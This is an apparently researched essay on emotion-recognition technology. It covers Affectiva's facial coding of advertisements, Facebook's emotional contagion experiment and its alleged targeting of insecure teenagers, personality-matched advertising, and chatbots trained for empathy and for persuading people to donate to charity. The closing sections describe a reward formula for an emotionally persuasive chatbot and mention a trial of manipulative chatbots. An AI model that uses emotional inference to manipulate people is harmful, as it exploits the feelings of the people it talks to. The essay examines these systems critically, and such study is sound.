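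Picard came to autism partly by chance. She told NPR in *How Did That Ad Make You Feel?* (2012) that her group was training computers on Disney cartoons when a friend asked whether she had considered using the technology for autism. El Kaliouby joined her at MIT in 2006, and that year the two argued for combining affective computing with autism research in *Affective Computing and Autism*, written with Simon Baron-Cohen, a Cambridge autism researcher. They wrote that computers, like most autistic people, do not naturally interpret faces and tones of voice, so autistic people who had worked out social rules step by step could help engineers do the same for machines. They also argued that sensors could give autistic people a readout of what others were feeling, and compared wearable sensors to a hearing aid, which the wearer can take off.

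One early prototype was a head-worn camera that read the face of the person opposite and told the wearer through a headset, "This person is bored." The founders soon dropped it. MIT News attributes the decision to growing industry interest and "a big push" from Frank Moss, then director of the Media Lab, which draws funding from a consortium of member companies. The founders instead built a version that ran on internet servers and founded Affectiva to sell it. Mentors at MIT helped them shape the pitch, and el Kaliouby said the key was learning to tell "a product story instead of a technology story".

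The founders also gave a scientific reason for working with advertisers. They needed thousands of recordings of spontaneous reactions to recognise real expressions, and marketers who wanted to test advertisements could supply them. Picard told NPR that the data could be invaluable to advertisers and even to autism research.

Affectiva's clients included Kellogg, Unilever, Mars and Millward Brown, a market research company that used the software to test Super Bowl commercials. El Kaliouby told PBS NewsHour that Affectiva had worked with 1,400 brands by 2016. In *Computers can't read your mind yet, but they're getting closer*, Darrow (2015) described a machine that Hershey planned to put in shops to give customers a chocolate if they smiled. Because customers might smile just to get the chocolate, their smiles would be weak evidence of their mood.

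El Kaliouby also wanted Affectiva to become "the emotion layer of the Internet". She compared future websites to shop assistants who read customers' cues and decide whether and how to approach them. This would be emotional targeting, unlike advertisement testing, where the advertiser uses the results to choose one version for everybody.

People and software clearly moved from the MIT Media Lab to Affectiva. Picard was the company's chief scientist until 2013 while remaining at MIT, and Daniel McDuff, a doctoral student in her group who tested the software on advertisements, became its director of research. The company's product, Affdex, grew out of the Media Lab's software, but by 2013 it also used a face tracker licensed from Google and classifiers trained on webcam images. There is less evidence that recordings of autistic people went into Affdex. Most of the data came from people watching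 advertisements and other media, and by 2015 the company said it had data on 3.2 million faces from 75 countries. Researchers also used some of the data. McDuff, Demirdjian and colleagues analyzed more than 1,500 facial responses in *Predicting Online Media Effectiveness Based on Smile Responses Gathered Over the Internet* (2013), and the recordings later became a research dataset, AM-FED.

In 2018 Affectiva turned its technology to another new use, road safety, with software that monitors drivers for drowsiness and distraction. Its competitor Smart Eye later bought the company for $73.5 million, mostly in shares.

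### How facial coding scores an advertisement

Facial coding infers emotional reactions from scored muscle movements. A trained person can take five or six hours to code one minute of video by hand. In *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent*, McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2015) used Affectiva's software to code 3.7 million frames. Mars and the Media Lab's member companies paid for the study. Its 1,223 participants, in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, each watched ten of 170 advertisements at home in front of a webcam. The advertisements were mostly for sweets, pet food, and instant rice and pasta.

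In each frame, the software finds the face, tracks 22 points on it and analyses the pattern of edges in the image. Classifiers trained on images labelled by human coders give scores from 0 to 1 for a smile, a raised eyebrow and an expression of disgust. Another score, from −1 to 1, measures how positive the face looks overall. Across frames, these scores form curves for each viewer. Given one smiling face and one unsmiling face, the smile classifier would score the smiling one higher about 97% of the time, while the equivalent figure for raised eyebrows was 77%.

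Most viewers' curves are nearly flat because the software detected no expression in 83% of frames, and none at all in almost half of the recordings. Averaging across the viewers of each advertisement, about 72 people, is more informative. Their combined smile curve might rise gradually towards a joke and fall after it.

McDuff and colleagues reduced each of the four average curves to its mean, maximum, minimum and overall slope. They trained a classifier on these 16 numbers, the product category and the country to separate advertisements that scored above the median from the rest. The scores came from questionnaires. Viewers rated how much they liked each advertisement and, three days before the viewing and again just after it, how likely they were to buy each brand.

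The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring advertisement above a randomly chosen low-scoring one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the model predicted | All advertisements | Amusing advertisements only | Test on new viewers as well as new advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above-median liking | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
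| Above-median change in intention to buy | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The paper's abstract gives the figures for amusing advertisements, which are the highest. Across all the advertisements, the best models classified 125 of 165 correctly for liking and 115 of 163 for intention to buy. With facial data alone, the AUC for liking fell from 0.84 to 0.78. McDuff and colleagues do not report how well the models would have performed with only product category and country, so part of their accuracy may not come from facial data. The sample was also selective, since fewer than a quarter of the people who started the survey had a working webcam and agreed to be recorded.

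Liking an advertisement was almost unrelated to wanting the product, with a correlation of 0.07. In the example advertisements that raised intention to buy, the brand tended to appear just before the peak in smiling, which suggests that a joke helps more when viewers connect it with the product. McDuff and Berger (2020), in *Why Do Some Advertisements Get Shared More than Others?*, likewise found that not every emotion viewers expressed made them share more.

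If smiles correlate with high ratings, a model can use them to predict ratings without identifying what a viewer feels. These uses therefore don't depend on how scientists resolve the dispute over reading emotion from faces.

### From stated intentions to sales

People can say they will buy a chocolate bar and then not buy it, so advertisers care more about sales than stated intentions. Affectiva's *Do Emotions in Advertising Drive Sales?* (2013) summarises a study of 1,153 people and 115 commercials for which the researchers had sales data. Affectiva says surveys and facial expressions both predicted sales, and adding facial expressions to surveys made them 8% better at separating good performers from bad ones.

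Szirtes, Orozco and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral cues help predict impact of advertising on future sales*, describe the same study's results as mixed. Most of them worked for Realeyes, a rival of Affectiva that also sells facial coding. By their account, facial responses outperformed surveys only after the researchers discarded the average performers, which were half the data, and combining the two brought no significant improvement. They also say that the sales predictions in McDuff's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Affective Responses for Predicting Media Effectiveness* (2014), were close to random until he removed one of four product categories. As a competitor, Realeyes has an interest in these criticisms, but the psychologist Jeffrey Cohn co-wrote both this paper and the 2015 study that used Affectiva's software.

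Realeyes then tried to do better, using a measure of "sales lift" that Mars supplied for 147 commercials. The measure compared the purchases of people who had seen each commercial with those of people who had not. The researchers recorded 18,793 people in six countries and used 12,262 of the sessions. Their model, based on changes in smiles, surprise, disgust and head position, separated commercials with high and low sales lift with an AUC of 0.75. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 53% for a random baseline. Research Live, a market research trade publication, reported a similar figure in *Emotion measurement predicts sales lift with 75% accuracy*.

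The model did poorly on confectionery when trained on the other product categories, with an AUC of 0.61, and was close to chance in Russia when trained on the other countries, at 0.53. Its AUC of 0.80 for food came from only 12 commercials, two of which had high sales lift. An increase in disgust near the end of a commercial predicted sales about as well as an increase in smiling did, so the model was probably not just detecting enjoyment. When Szirtes and colleagues gave a classifier features like McDuff's from their own recordings, its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.58, depending on the test. The features were not exact copies, but this is still a poor result for a method that was already on sale.

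Even an accurate prediction would not show that facial coding makes advertising more persuasive. Mars's comparison of buyers estimates a commercial's effect on sales, and the model learns which facial reactions accompany the effective ones. Smiles might help cause those sales, or they might be common among viewers of well-made commercials. El Kaliouby said clients usually respond to the results by editing the advertisement, perhaps shortening it or changing when the brand appears. None of these studies tested whether this helps, which a company could do by giving one group of editors the facial curves and another group ordinary survey results, then comparing the sales from their advertisements.

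### The 2012 presidential debate

Affectiva and MIT researchers applied the same method to politics in *Measuring Voter's Candidate Preference Based on Affective Responses to Election Debates* (McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues, 2013). They used five clips, each about a minute long, from the third debate between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. They put the clips online the day after the debate, and *New Scientist* promoted the test on its website. The 237 unpaid volunteers produced 917 recordings, of which 611 showed enough of the face to analyse. After each clip, viewers had to choose which candidate they preferred.

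The researchers divided each recording into ten equal parts, took the most positive facial score in each, and added measures of total smiling and smirking. A model using these 12 numbers predicted eligible voters' stated preferences with 73.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 75% for eligible voters who were independent or had no party.

The two camps' facial expressions differed most when Obama answered Romney's complaint about the number of navy ships with "We have these things called aircraft carriers". People who already supported Obama probably enjoyed this more. The survey had asked about party and candidate preference before the clips began, so many of the later answers may have repeated a choice already made. The study shows that a face can reveal which side someone is on, but studying persuasion would have required looking at people who changed their minds.

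The researchers also did not report whether faces predicted preference better than party affiliation did, which a campaign can learn without a camera. This omission matters less for independents, but the sample was a poor guide to American voters of any kind because two-thirds of the recordings showed men and only 8% came from Republicans.

Other researchers and companies ran similar tests. *A future in sitcoms after the election?* (2012) reports that a team at Murdoch University in Australia measured smiles and skin signals during the 2012 debates. O'Brien's *Emotion AI Reveals Which U.S. Democratic Candidate is Resonating Best with Voters* recounts that Realeyes tested reactions to clips of Kamala Harris and Joe Biden in 2019. On Affectiva's blog, el Kaliouby and Kross wrote that a natural next step was to study how emotional responses to political advertisements relate to voter preference,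 and wondered what emotion it takes to "drive interest in (or away from!) a candidate". By then the company was interested in what sways voters as well as in predicting their preferences. None of these tests shows that a campaign won votes with facial coding.

### Autism as showcase and testbed

Nagy's *Autism and the Making of Emotion AI* (2022) helps explain what autism contributed to Affectiva's business. Nagy argues that developers of emotion recognition used autism as a "charismatic use-case", a source of ideas about how to make emotion computable, and a testbed. In Nagy's account, this made disability a resource for surveillance capitalism, in which companies profit from data about people's lives, and helped turn emotional data into a corporate asset.

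The developers' own writing supports much of this. The 2006 paper proposed learning from autistic people how to make social rules explicit for machines. According to MIT News, el Kaliouby and Picard applied the software to autism research while training it on large amounts of data. Autism also remained prominent in press coverage after the company had set aside the head-worn aid to focus on advertising. But Picard was already teaching computers to recognise emotion when her friend suggested autism, and advertising supplied much of the data that made the commercial product work. Autism therefore explains the company's early direction and public image better than the accuracy of its software.

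The intention to help autistic people was also more than publicity. In a 2010 article, Picard described Jodie, a young autistic woman who wore a wristband that measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal. Jodie was pacing to cope with a delay before a talk until a friend told her to stop. The data showed that her arousal fell while she paced and rose after she stopped and began making repetitive movements. After seeing this, the friend said he would not tell her to stop pacing again. This is a single anecdote from a founder of Affectiva, but in it the measurement helped an autistic person by leading her friend to accept her way of coping.

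Affectiva's software later returned to autism support. In 2016 another company, Brain Power, was using it in a clinical trial of games on Google Glass, a head-worn display. The games taught autistic children to look at faces and recognise emotions. PBS NewsHour filmed eight-year-old Matthew Krieger, whose mother began to cry because he seemed to be looking at her in a new way. Matthew had also found he could earn points by looking at the screen while his mother's eyes were still visible through it. Ned Sahin, who ran the trial, said it was too early to know whether the feedback helped children teach themselves these skills. Advertisers already had a validation study with more than a thousand viewers.

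Some critics object to the therapy as well as the advertising. In *Nudged to Normal*, Wentz (2021) argues that smart glasses for autistic children are themselves a form of commercial surveillance and "hardly innocent". *The Infopolitics of feeling*, a close reading of el Kaliouby's autobiography, argues that the book portrays autistic people as unfeeling and in need of a cure, and that facial emotion recognition treats some ways of expressing emotion as correct. This objection applies well to a game that rewards a child for eye contact, but poorly to Jodie's wristband, which led a friend to accept behaviour he had been trying to correct.

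With the prototype headset, an autistic wearer learned how someone else seemed to feel, whereas in an advertising test, a company learns how the viewer seems to feel. Affectiva relied on consent to make such tests acceptable. Viewers agreed to turn on their cameras, and El Kaliouby told PBS that the company had "veered away" from uses that collected emotional data without consent.

### Facial coding in 2026

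Affectiva's core business is still testing advertisements by recording viewers as they watch. Kantar, the market research group that absorbed Millward Brown, offers Affectiva's facial coding in its advertising tests. Kantar's *Express your emotions* says that the software distinguishes engaging and "sales effective" advertisements from others, and that almost every advertisement produces a detectable response in at least some viewers. The first claim is a vendor's, and the published evidence on sales is weaker than its wording suggests. The second is consistent with the 2015 study.

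Some companies now offer predictions without recruiting new viewers. MediaPost's *AI Tool Uses Human Emotion To Predict Ad Outcomes* (August 2026) describes a tool that forecasts people's emotional reaction to an advertisement within minutes, drawing on millions of possible reactions and several hundred items of content. One way to build such a tool is to train a model on past advertisements and the reactions they produced, then give it a new advertisement. The savings could be large, since Realeyes had recruited an average of 277 people for each panel and lost about a third of the sessions to poor recordings and other problems.

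These models have not necessarily replaced live viewers, and they may not predict sales as well. A model trained on old reactions is likely to be least reliable for new products, unfamiliar markets and jokes unlike those in its training data. Realeyes had trouble with confectionery and Russia even when it could record the audience. Cheap predictions also encourage advertisers to generate hundreds of versions and choose the one with the highest score, which may have scored highest because of the model's mistakes. Testing the top-scoring versions on real people would catch some of these errors.

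A viewer can withhold consent by refusing to turn on a webcam, but has no similar way to refuse when a company uses no live audience and predicts their reaction from recordings of other people.

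## Facebook and Meta: inferring moods and selling attention

Affectiva had to ask viewers to turn on a webcam, but Facebook's users were already writing about their feelings on its site, and the company could also record what they liked, shared and deleted. The company, now called Meta, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, which gave it a reason to study emotion regardless of research in elder care or autism support.

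In the best-documented case of Facebook's work on emotion, the company borrowed from academic psychology. No public evidence shows that people, data or software moved into this work from care technology.

### The emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to test whether the emotion in their friends' posts affected what they wrote. The News Feed is the stream of posts that users see when they open the site. Friends post more than anyone can read, so an algorithm was already choosing what to show. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Kramer worked for Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University at the time.

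The software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the relevant list in Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program psychologists use to study language. Some users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, the software left out each targeted post with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user's ID number. The posts stayed visible on friends' own pages. Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. The groups needed separate controls because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones, so leaving out a tenth of the positive posts removed about twice as many posts as leaving out a tenth of the negative ones.

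Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. These effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations.

Kramer and colleagues argued that even an effect of 0.001 standard deviations mattered at Facebook's scale, because in early 2013 it would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But word counts measure feelings only roughly. A post that says "not happy" contains a positive word, and people may write more soberly among sober posts without feeling any worse.

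People also wrote 3.3% fewer words when the filter reduced the positive posts in their feeds, and 0.3% fewer when it reduced the negative ones. The paper describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. Facebook sells advertising space beside those posts, so the 3.3% drop was probably of more interest to the company than the change in emotional wording, which was about one word in a thousand. The filter did not take into account how the reader felt. The experiment is evidence that Facebook could stir emotion slightly, but it did not test persuasion, because the researchers did not measure whether anyone bought or believed anything as a result.

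Because the effects were so small, the main objection was to the lack of consent. According to the paper, users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. A month after publication, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on human research, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The university's rules did not apply to the company, and the journal could object only because Facebook had chosen to publish.

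### The leaked document about teenagers

In 2017 *The Australian* newspaper obtained a confidential document in which two Facebook executives in Australia described what the company could infer about young people's feelings. According to SFist (2017), the document covered users as young as 14, mentioned "moments when young people need a confidence boost", and was reportedly part of a pitch to a major Australian bank. It listed feelings including anxious, defeated, insecure, stressed and worthless. Facebook monitored posts and pictures in real time to detect them, according to IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals*. Cabulea (2017) reported in *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* that the analysis drew on data from more than six million young people.

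Facebook called the newspaper's premise misleading and said it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". According to RNZ's *What's on your mind?* (2017), a spokeswoman also denied that the company gave the information to advertisers and said the research had not followed its usual process.

The document and the denial can both be accurate. Machkovech (2017), in *Facebook helped advertisers target teens who feel "worthless"*, reports that the document described younger users posting more about "building confidence" early in the week and more about their achievements at the weekend. An advertiser who knew this could run a campaign on Mondays without any special tool. That would still be emotional targeting, even though the advertiser would have no estimate of any one teenager's mood.

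In a letter to Meta published in April 2025, Charles Grassley, chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted from internal messages about the affair and called the 2017 denial apparently misleading (Grassley, 2025). In the messages, Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's vice president for global public policy, asked whether the company really couldn't confirm that it did not target "on the basis of insecurity or how someone is feeling". Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." The exchange shows that senior staff could not rule out the practice, but it does not identify a campaign that used it.

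Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, told Grassley's office that the company could tell when a girl aged 13 to 17 had deleted a selfie, and that advertisers would then show her beauty or weight-loss products. In her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she said that emotional targeting was widespread throughout her years at the company and drew on posts, deleted posts, private conversations and data bought from brokers.

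Wynn-Williams cited 2016 marketing research that advised brands on how to "tap into emotions", which could mean ordinary emotional appeals, and a patent application for inferring personality traits, including emotional stability, from what users write. Neither document shows that Facebook sold access to insecure teenagers. She worked on policy, so she is a better witness to what executives said than to how the advertising system worked. She could not recall any executives showing concern for teenagers' well-being, but did recall their concern that the public would learn about emotional targeting. Meta has continued to rely on its 2017 statement. None of this evidence includes sales figures, so even if the allegations are true, it is unclear whether targeting teenagers at low moments increased sales.

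### Advertisements matched to personality

Advertisers can also try to match their messages to personality, which shows in what people choose to like. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested whether advertisements sell more when they suit the recipient's personality. Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes, the pages and topics users had marked as interesting, but not by personality. The researchers had a database, myPersonality, with the Likes of millions of users and their scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire. They calculated the average score of the people behind each Like and used the Likes with the most extreme averages. People who liked "Making People Laugh" were probably extraverted, and those who liked the science fiction series *Stargate* were probably introverted.

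In the first experiment, a beauty retailer showed advertisements written for extraverts and advertisements written for introverts to women of both types. The second used the same design for a crossword app, but replaced extraversion with openness to experience, the preference for novelty over convention. The third compared a puzzle game's usual advertisement with one written for introverts, and tested both only on introverts.

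| Product | People reached | Sales or installs per 100,000 people, matched advertisement | Sales or installs per 100,000 people, mismatched or usual advertisement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 3,129,993 | 15 | 10 | 54% |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 661 | 507 | 30% |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 374 | 324 | 15% |

The large percentages represent small numbers of buyers. The beauty campaign made 390 sales in all, and matching added about five buyers per 100,000 women but made no difference to how many clicked. In the crossword experiment, only people low in openness responded clearly better to the matching advertisement. People high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the advertisement written for people low in openness, though that difference was not statistically significant. The puzzle game's tailored advertisement, which began "Phew! Hard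 day?", may also have been better written, though a further analysis by Matz and colleagues suggests that this was not the whole explanation.

A more serious objection is that different advertisements may reach different kinds of people. Facebook auctions each advertising space, and the winner depends on the advertiser's bid and on a prediction of how the user will respond. In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) describe a landscaper who compares an advertisement about beautiful gardens with one about saving water. The platform randomly divides users into those who may see the first and those who may see the second. Within each half, its algorithm then picks the people most likely to respond to that advertisement. If the water-saving version wins, its message may be better, or the algorithm may have shown it to more receptive people. The landscaper cannot tell which,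 and the bias can even make the worse message look better.

The same could have happened in the experiments by Matz and colleagues. Within the extraverted audience, Facebook may have shown the lively beauty advertisement to one kind of woman and the quiet one to another. Testing both versions on both audiences does not remove the problem, because the algorithm selects viewers separately for each pairing. In the crossword experiment, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience and the other reached 8,926. This may reflect uneven delivery, although differences in budget or bidding might also explain it.

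Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured uneven delivery across 181,890 of Meta's comparisons between advertisements. They compared the audiences on characteristics such as age, gender and number of friends, and on Meta's own numerical profiles of users. The audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations in 22% of these checks. The figure was 0.16% across 3,204 tests that compared people eligible to see a campaign with people from whom Meta withheld it. Three of the five researchers are regular Meta employees and a fourth works there part-time. The researchers defend the uneven delivery as intentional, since advertisers want to know how a campaign will perform in normal use. They found no imbalance in 20 tests whose settings were identical for every version.

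These tests came long after the experiments by Matz and colleagues, so the size of the bias in the earlier results is unknown. Those results are fair evidence that a matched campaign could sell more through Facebook, but weaker evidence that the matched wording itself persuaded people.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing who sees which advertisements. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) did this with political advertisements that had run on Facebook in Britain. A language model estimated how well the text of each would appeal to people high or low in openness, and participants saw some advertisements that matched their personality and some that did not. They rated the matched ones as more persuasive, even after a pop-up warned them about the targeting. This suggests that warning labels are a weak remedy, although people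 may rate a message as persuasive without changing their vote.

Automated delivery also makes Facebook's 2017 denial less reassuring. According to Burtch and colleagues, Meta's advertising system describes each user with 72 numbers that capture most of what is relevant to targeting, and none of them needs a label such as "insecure". An algorithm optimized for sales could therefore learn to reach insecure people even if no one offered a tool for targeting them. There is no public evidence that this happens, and an outsider would find it very hard to check.

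### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and promoted its ability to profile voters by personality. Much of its Facebook data came from a quiz app built by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University. The app collected data on the people who took the quiz and on their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Data and the idea of profiling people by personality clearly moved from academic research into politics, but nothing suggests that care technology was involved.

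Matz and colleagues mention news reports that a 2016 campaign used psychological profiles of millions of Americans to discourage them from voting, but describe the truth of the story as uncertain. It is unclear how much, if at all, the campaign used personality profiles. Nobody knows whether the profiles changed any votes, because there is no public randomised comparison of the campaign's personality-matched and ordinary messages.

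Their own experiments cannot settle the matter, because installing a crossword app is a small decision with no rival campaign arguing against it, while most voters already have a party. Even a very small effect could have been enough in 2016, when fewer than 80,000 votes across three states decided the presidency, but the narrow margin is not evidence that there was an effect.

### Conversations with Meta's AI

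Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's voice and text conversations with its AI features to choose the advertisements and posts they see. This gives the company a way to learn what people care about beyond their Likes and public posts. More than a billion people were using its assistant each month. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for hiking boots.

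Meta said that it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people advertisements. The list does not include emotion, and the company's announcement does not mention inferring moods. A conversation about depression would presumably count as health, but it is less clear how Meta would treat one about a lonely weekend or a humiliating day at work. The company promised these exclusions only for advertisements, not for recommended posts.

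Fortune (2025) reported that users cannot opt out and that the policy would not apply in Britain, South Korea or the European Union, "at least initially". Meta said only that it was introducing the change in "most regions". Users can adjust their advertising preferences, and WhatsApp conversations do not affect advertisements on Meta's other services unless the user has linked the accounts.

In July 2026 news outlets reported that Meta had applied for a patent on a wearable device that would estimate emotions from speech. The device would record its wearer continuously and pick up sighs and laughter, according to Toohey's *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) reports that software would transcribe the words and analyse tone, pace, pauses and breathing. Analysing sound as well as words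 could catch things that text misses, such as an "I'm fine" said in a flat voice, but a sigh, like a scowl, does not signal the same emotion in everyone.

DoNews' *Meta专利曝光AI情绪追踪可穿戴设备*, a short Chinese trade report, says that the device could also listen at set times for whether the wearer had taken their medication, and that the patent application mentions using the data to target advertisements. If the report is right, the application covers both medication checks, which ElliQ does for older people, and targeted advertising, which ElliQ's maker has promised to stay out of. This isn't evidence that Meta took the idea from care robots, because a medication reminder is an obvious use for a device that listens all day.

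A patent application does not show that a product exists or ever will. When Matz and colleagues published their experiments in 2017, Facebook had already applied to patent a way of inferring personality from users' messages, but advertisers still could not select people by personality.

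## From emotional-support conversations to persuasive chatbots

Facebook's researchers were also trying to make chatbots more sympathetic. In 2018, its AI laboratory and the University of Washington released EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 conversations about emotional experiences. In 2022, researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Patna used it to train a chatbot that asked people for charity donations.

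The move from emotional support to persuasion is easier to follow than those at Affectiva and Meta because the researchers described their data and methods in print. Persuasion researchers used data and techniques from empathy research, and some researchers worked on both. They tested the systems' requests for donations to Save the Children, a children's charity, only in experiments and simulations.

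### Three collections of conversations

Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, wanted chatbots to recognise a person's feelings and reply accordingly, but found too few suitable public conversations to train them on. In each conversation in their dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, a speaker describes an experience that fits one of 32 emotion labels and a listener responds with empathy. The listener cannot see the label and has to work out the feeling from the conversation. One conversation labelled "grateful", reproduced in *Perspective-taking and Pragmatics for Generating Empathetic Responses Focused on Emotion Causes* (2021), is about a mother who turned up with a birthday cake. Human judges found models that used this data more empathetic than models trained only on conversations from the internet.

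Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* that recognising a feeling is only part of helping someone. Their dataset, ESConv, therefore labels what the supporter does. They taught paid online workers a simplified version of the psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping, in which a supporter explores the problem, comforts the person and then suggests action. Hill's own second stage is insight, where the helper offers new interpretations of the person's behaviour. They replaced it with comforting because they thought it too risky for inexperienced supporters. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed the training.

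Before writing each message, the supporter chose one of eight labels: question, restatement, reflection of feelings, self-disclosure, reassurance, suggestion, information or "others". The people seeking help rated the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.04 before the conversation to 2.14 after it. Some of that fall comes from selection, because the researchers kept 1,053 of the 2,472 conversations they collected and improvement was one of the criteria.

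The chatbot tests are better evidence that the labels are useful. In 100 comparisons, people preferred a model trained to choose strategies 73 times and the same model without ESConv training 20 times. They also preferred the trained model to a version that chose strategies at random, by 56 to 36, so it matters when a supporter asks, comforts or advises. The dataset became a standard resource, with 330 citations by June 2025 according to *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026).

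The third collection, PersuasionForGood, contains 1,017 conversations in which one online worker tried to persuade another to donate part of their pay to Save the Children (Wang, Shi and colleagues, *Persuasion for Good*, 2019). Participants first answered questionnaires about their personality, moral views, values and decision-making style. In 300 of the conversations, the researchers labelled the persuaders' sentences with ten strategies, including logical appeals, emotional appeals, practical information about donating, and "self-modeling", in which persuaders say they will donate too.

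Among the people being persuaded, 54% donated. Practical information was the only strategy with a significant positive link to donating overall, and Wang and colleagues note that people who already meant to give may have asked for it. Emotional appeals had no significant overall effect. They were linked to more giving among extraverts, but the analysis tested many combinations of strategy and trait on only 252 people, and the researchers caution against overinterpreting the result. Roughly two in five of those who agreed to donate during the labelled conversations (88 people) then gave nothing, so donations are a better measure of success than promises made in a chat.

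### Researchers who worked on both

Zhou Yu co-wrote PersuasionForGood at the University of California, Davis, and ESConv two years later at Columbia University. Siyang Liu, Sahand Sabour and Minlie Huang, who also co-wrote ESConv, later ran the 2025 trial of manipulative chatbots described below. Between those two projects, Sabour led a study of Emohaa, a Chinese chatbot for mental health support.

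None of this suggests that anyone secretly diverted support research. Yu and her co-authors chose a charity as a relatively harmless first case, and wrote that people should know when they are talking to a machine and be able to reach the humans behind it. Sabour and his co-authors studied manipulation to warn about it. But developers never meant emotional support only for people in distress. Liu and colleagues listed "appeasing an angry customer" among its uses, alongside mental health support.

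The two fields also share methods. In *ToM-agent*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had a language model guess the other party's beliefs, desires and intentions, predict their next remark, and revise its guess when the actual remark differed. They tested the method on both empathetic and persuasive conversations.

### Rewarding empathy and persuasion together

Samad, Mishra and colleagues (2022), a team in Patna, believed that a well-reasoned appeal can fail if the speaker makes no emotional connection with the listener, so in *Empathetic Persuasion* they set out to train a chatbot to be both persuasive and empathetic. The PersuasionForGood dataset lacked the emotion labels they needed, so they used EmpatheticDialogues to supply them.

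First they merged similar emotions, such as "terrified" and "afraid", which reduced the 32 labels to 23. They trained a classifier on the merged labels and ran it on the charity conversations, and three annotators checked its labels in 385 of them. A second classifier, trained on the corrected labels, then scored the chatbot's replies. It identified the correct emotion about 58% of the time.

The chatbot was a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, that had already learned to imitate the charity conversations. At each step of the new training it wrote two possible replies. A reward formula scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In simplified form, the reward was

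R = 0.55E + 0.25S + 0.10C − 0.10O

where E is the match between the emotion in the chatbot's reply and the emotion in the reply a human persuader had given at the same point. S is the equivalent match for persuasion strategy, C is consistency, measured as similarity to the human's wording, and O is overlap with the chatbot's previous message. The published formula adds O, but Samad and colleagues describe it as a penalty for repetition, so the version here subtracts it.

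For both E and S, the score is p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, where p is the probability a classifier gives the human's label. The score ranges from −2 to 1 and is positive only when p is above two-thirds.

In one of the original conversations, someone asks whether the donation would come out of their pay, and the persuader confirms that it would. The strategy label is "donation information". Suppose that the emotion label is "trusting" and that the chatbot writes two replies. One answers the question and the other describes frightened children in a war zone. With invented probabilities, the reward works out as follows:

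| Part of the reward | Reply that answers the question | Reply about frightened children |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (E) | p = 0.9, score 0.7 | p = 0.1, score −1.7 |
| Strategy (S) | p = 0.9, score 0.7 | p = 0.1, score −1.7 |
| Consistency (C) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Overlap (O) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total reward | 0.60 | −1.36 |

The plain answer gets the higher reward because the human persuader gave a plain answer. If the human had talked about frightened children at that point, the other reply would have scored higher. The reward includes no estimate of the listener's feelings and doesn't depend on whether the listener donated, so the chatbot could learn as much from a persuader who failed as from one who succeeded. What the reward directly encouraged was an emotional style, though human persuaders presumably adjusted to their partners' feelings to some extent, and the chatbot may have picked up some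 of this by imitation.

The researchers chose the weights that gave the lowest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, so the large weight on emotion does not mean they found empathy more than twice as important as persuasion. The chosen weights scored 11.25, while a version with 0.1 on emotion and 0.7 on persuasion scored 11.26.

Twenty people chatted with the system and rated it from 1 to 5. Its average score for persuasiveness was 3.91, compared with 2.98 for the best earlier system. Users agreed to donate 68% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier system and 50% for the model without reinforcement learning. With 20 testers, the gap between 68% and 61% amounts to one or two people. The new system also differed from the earlier one in ways other than its emotion reward, so the comparison cannot show that empathy caused this small gain.

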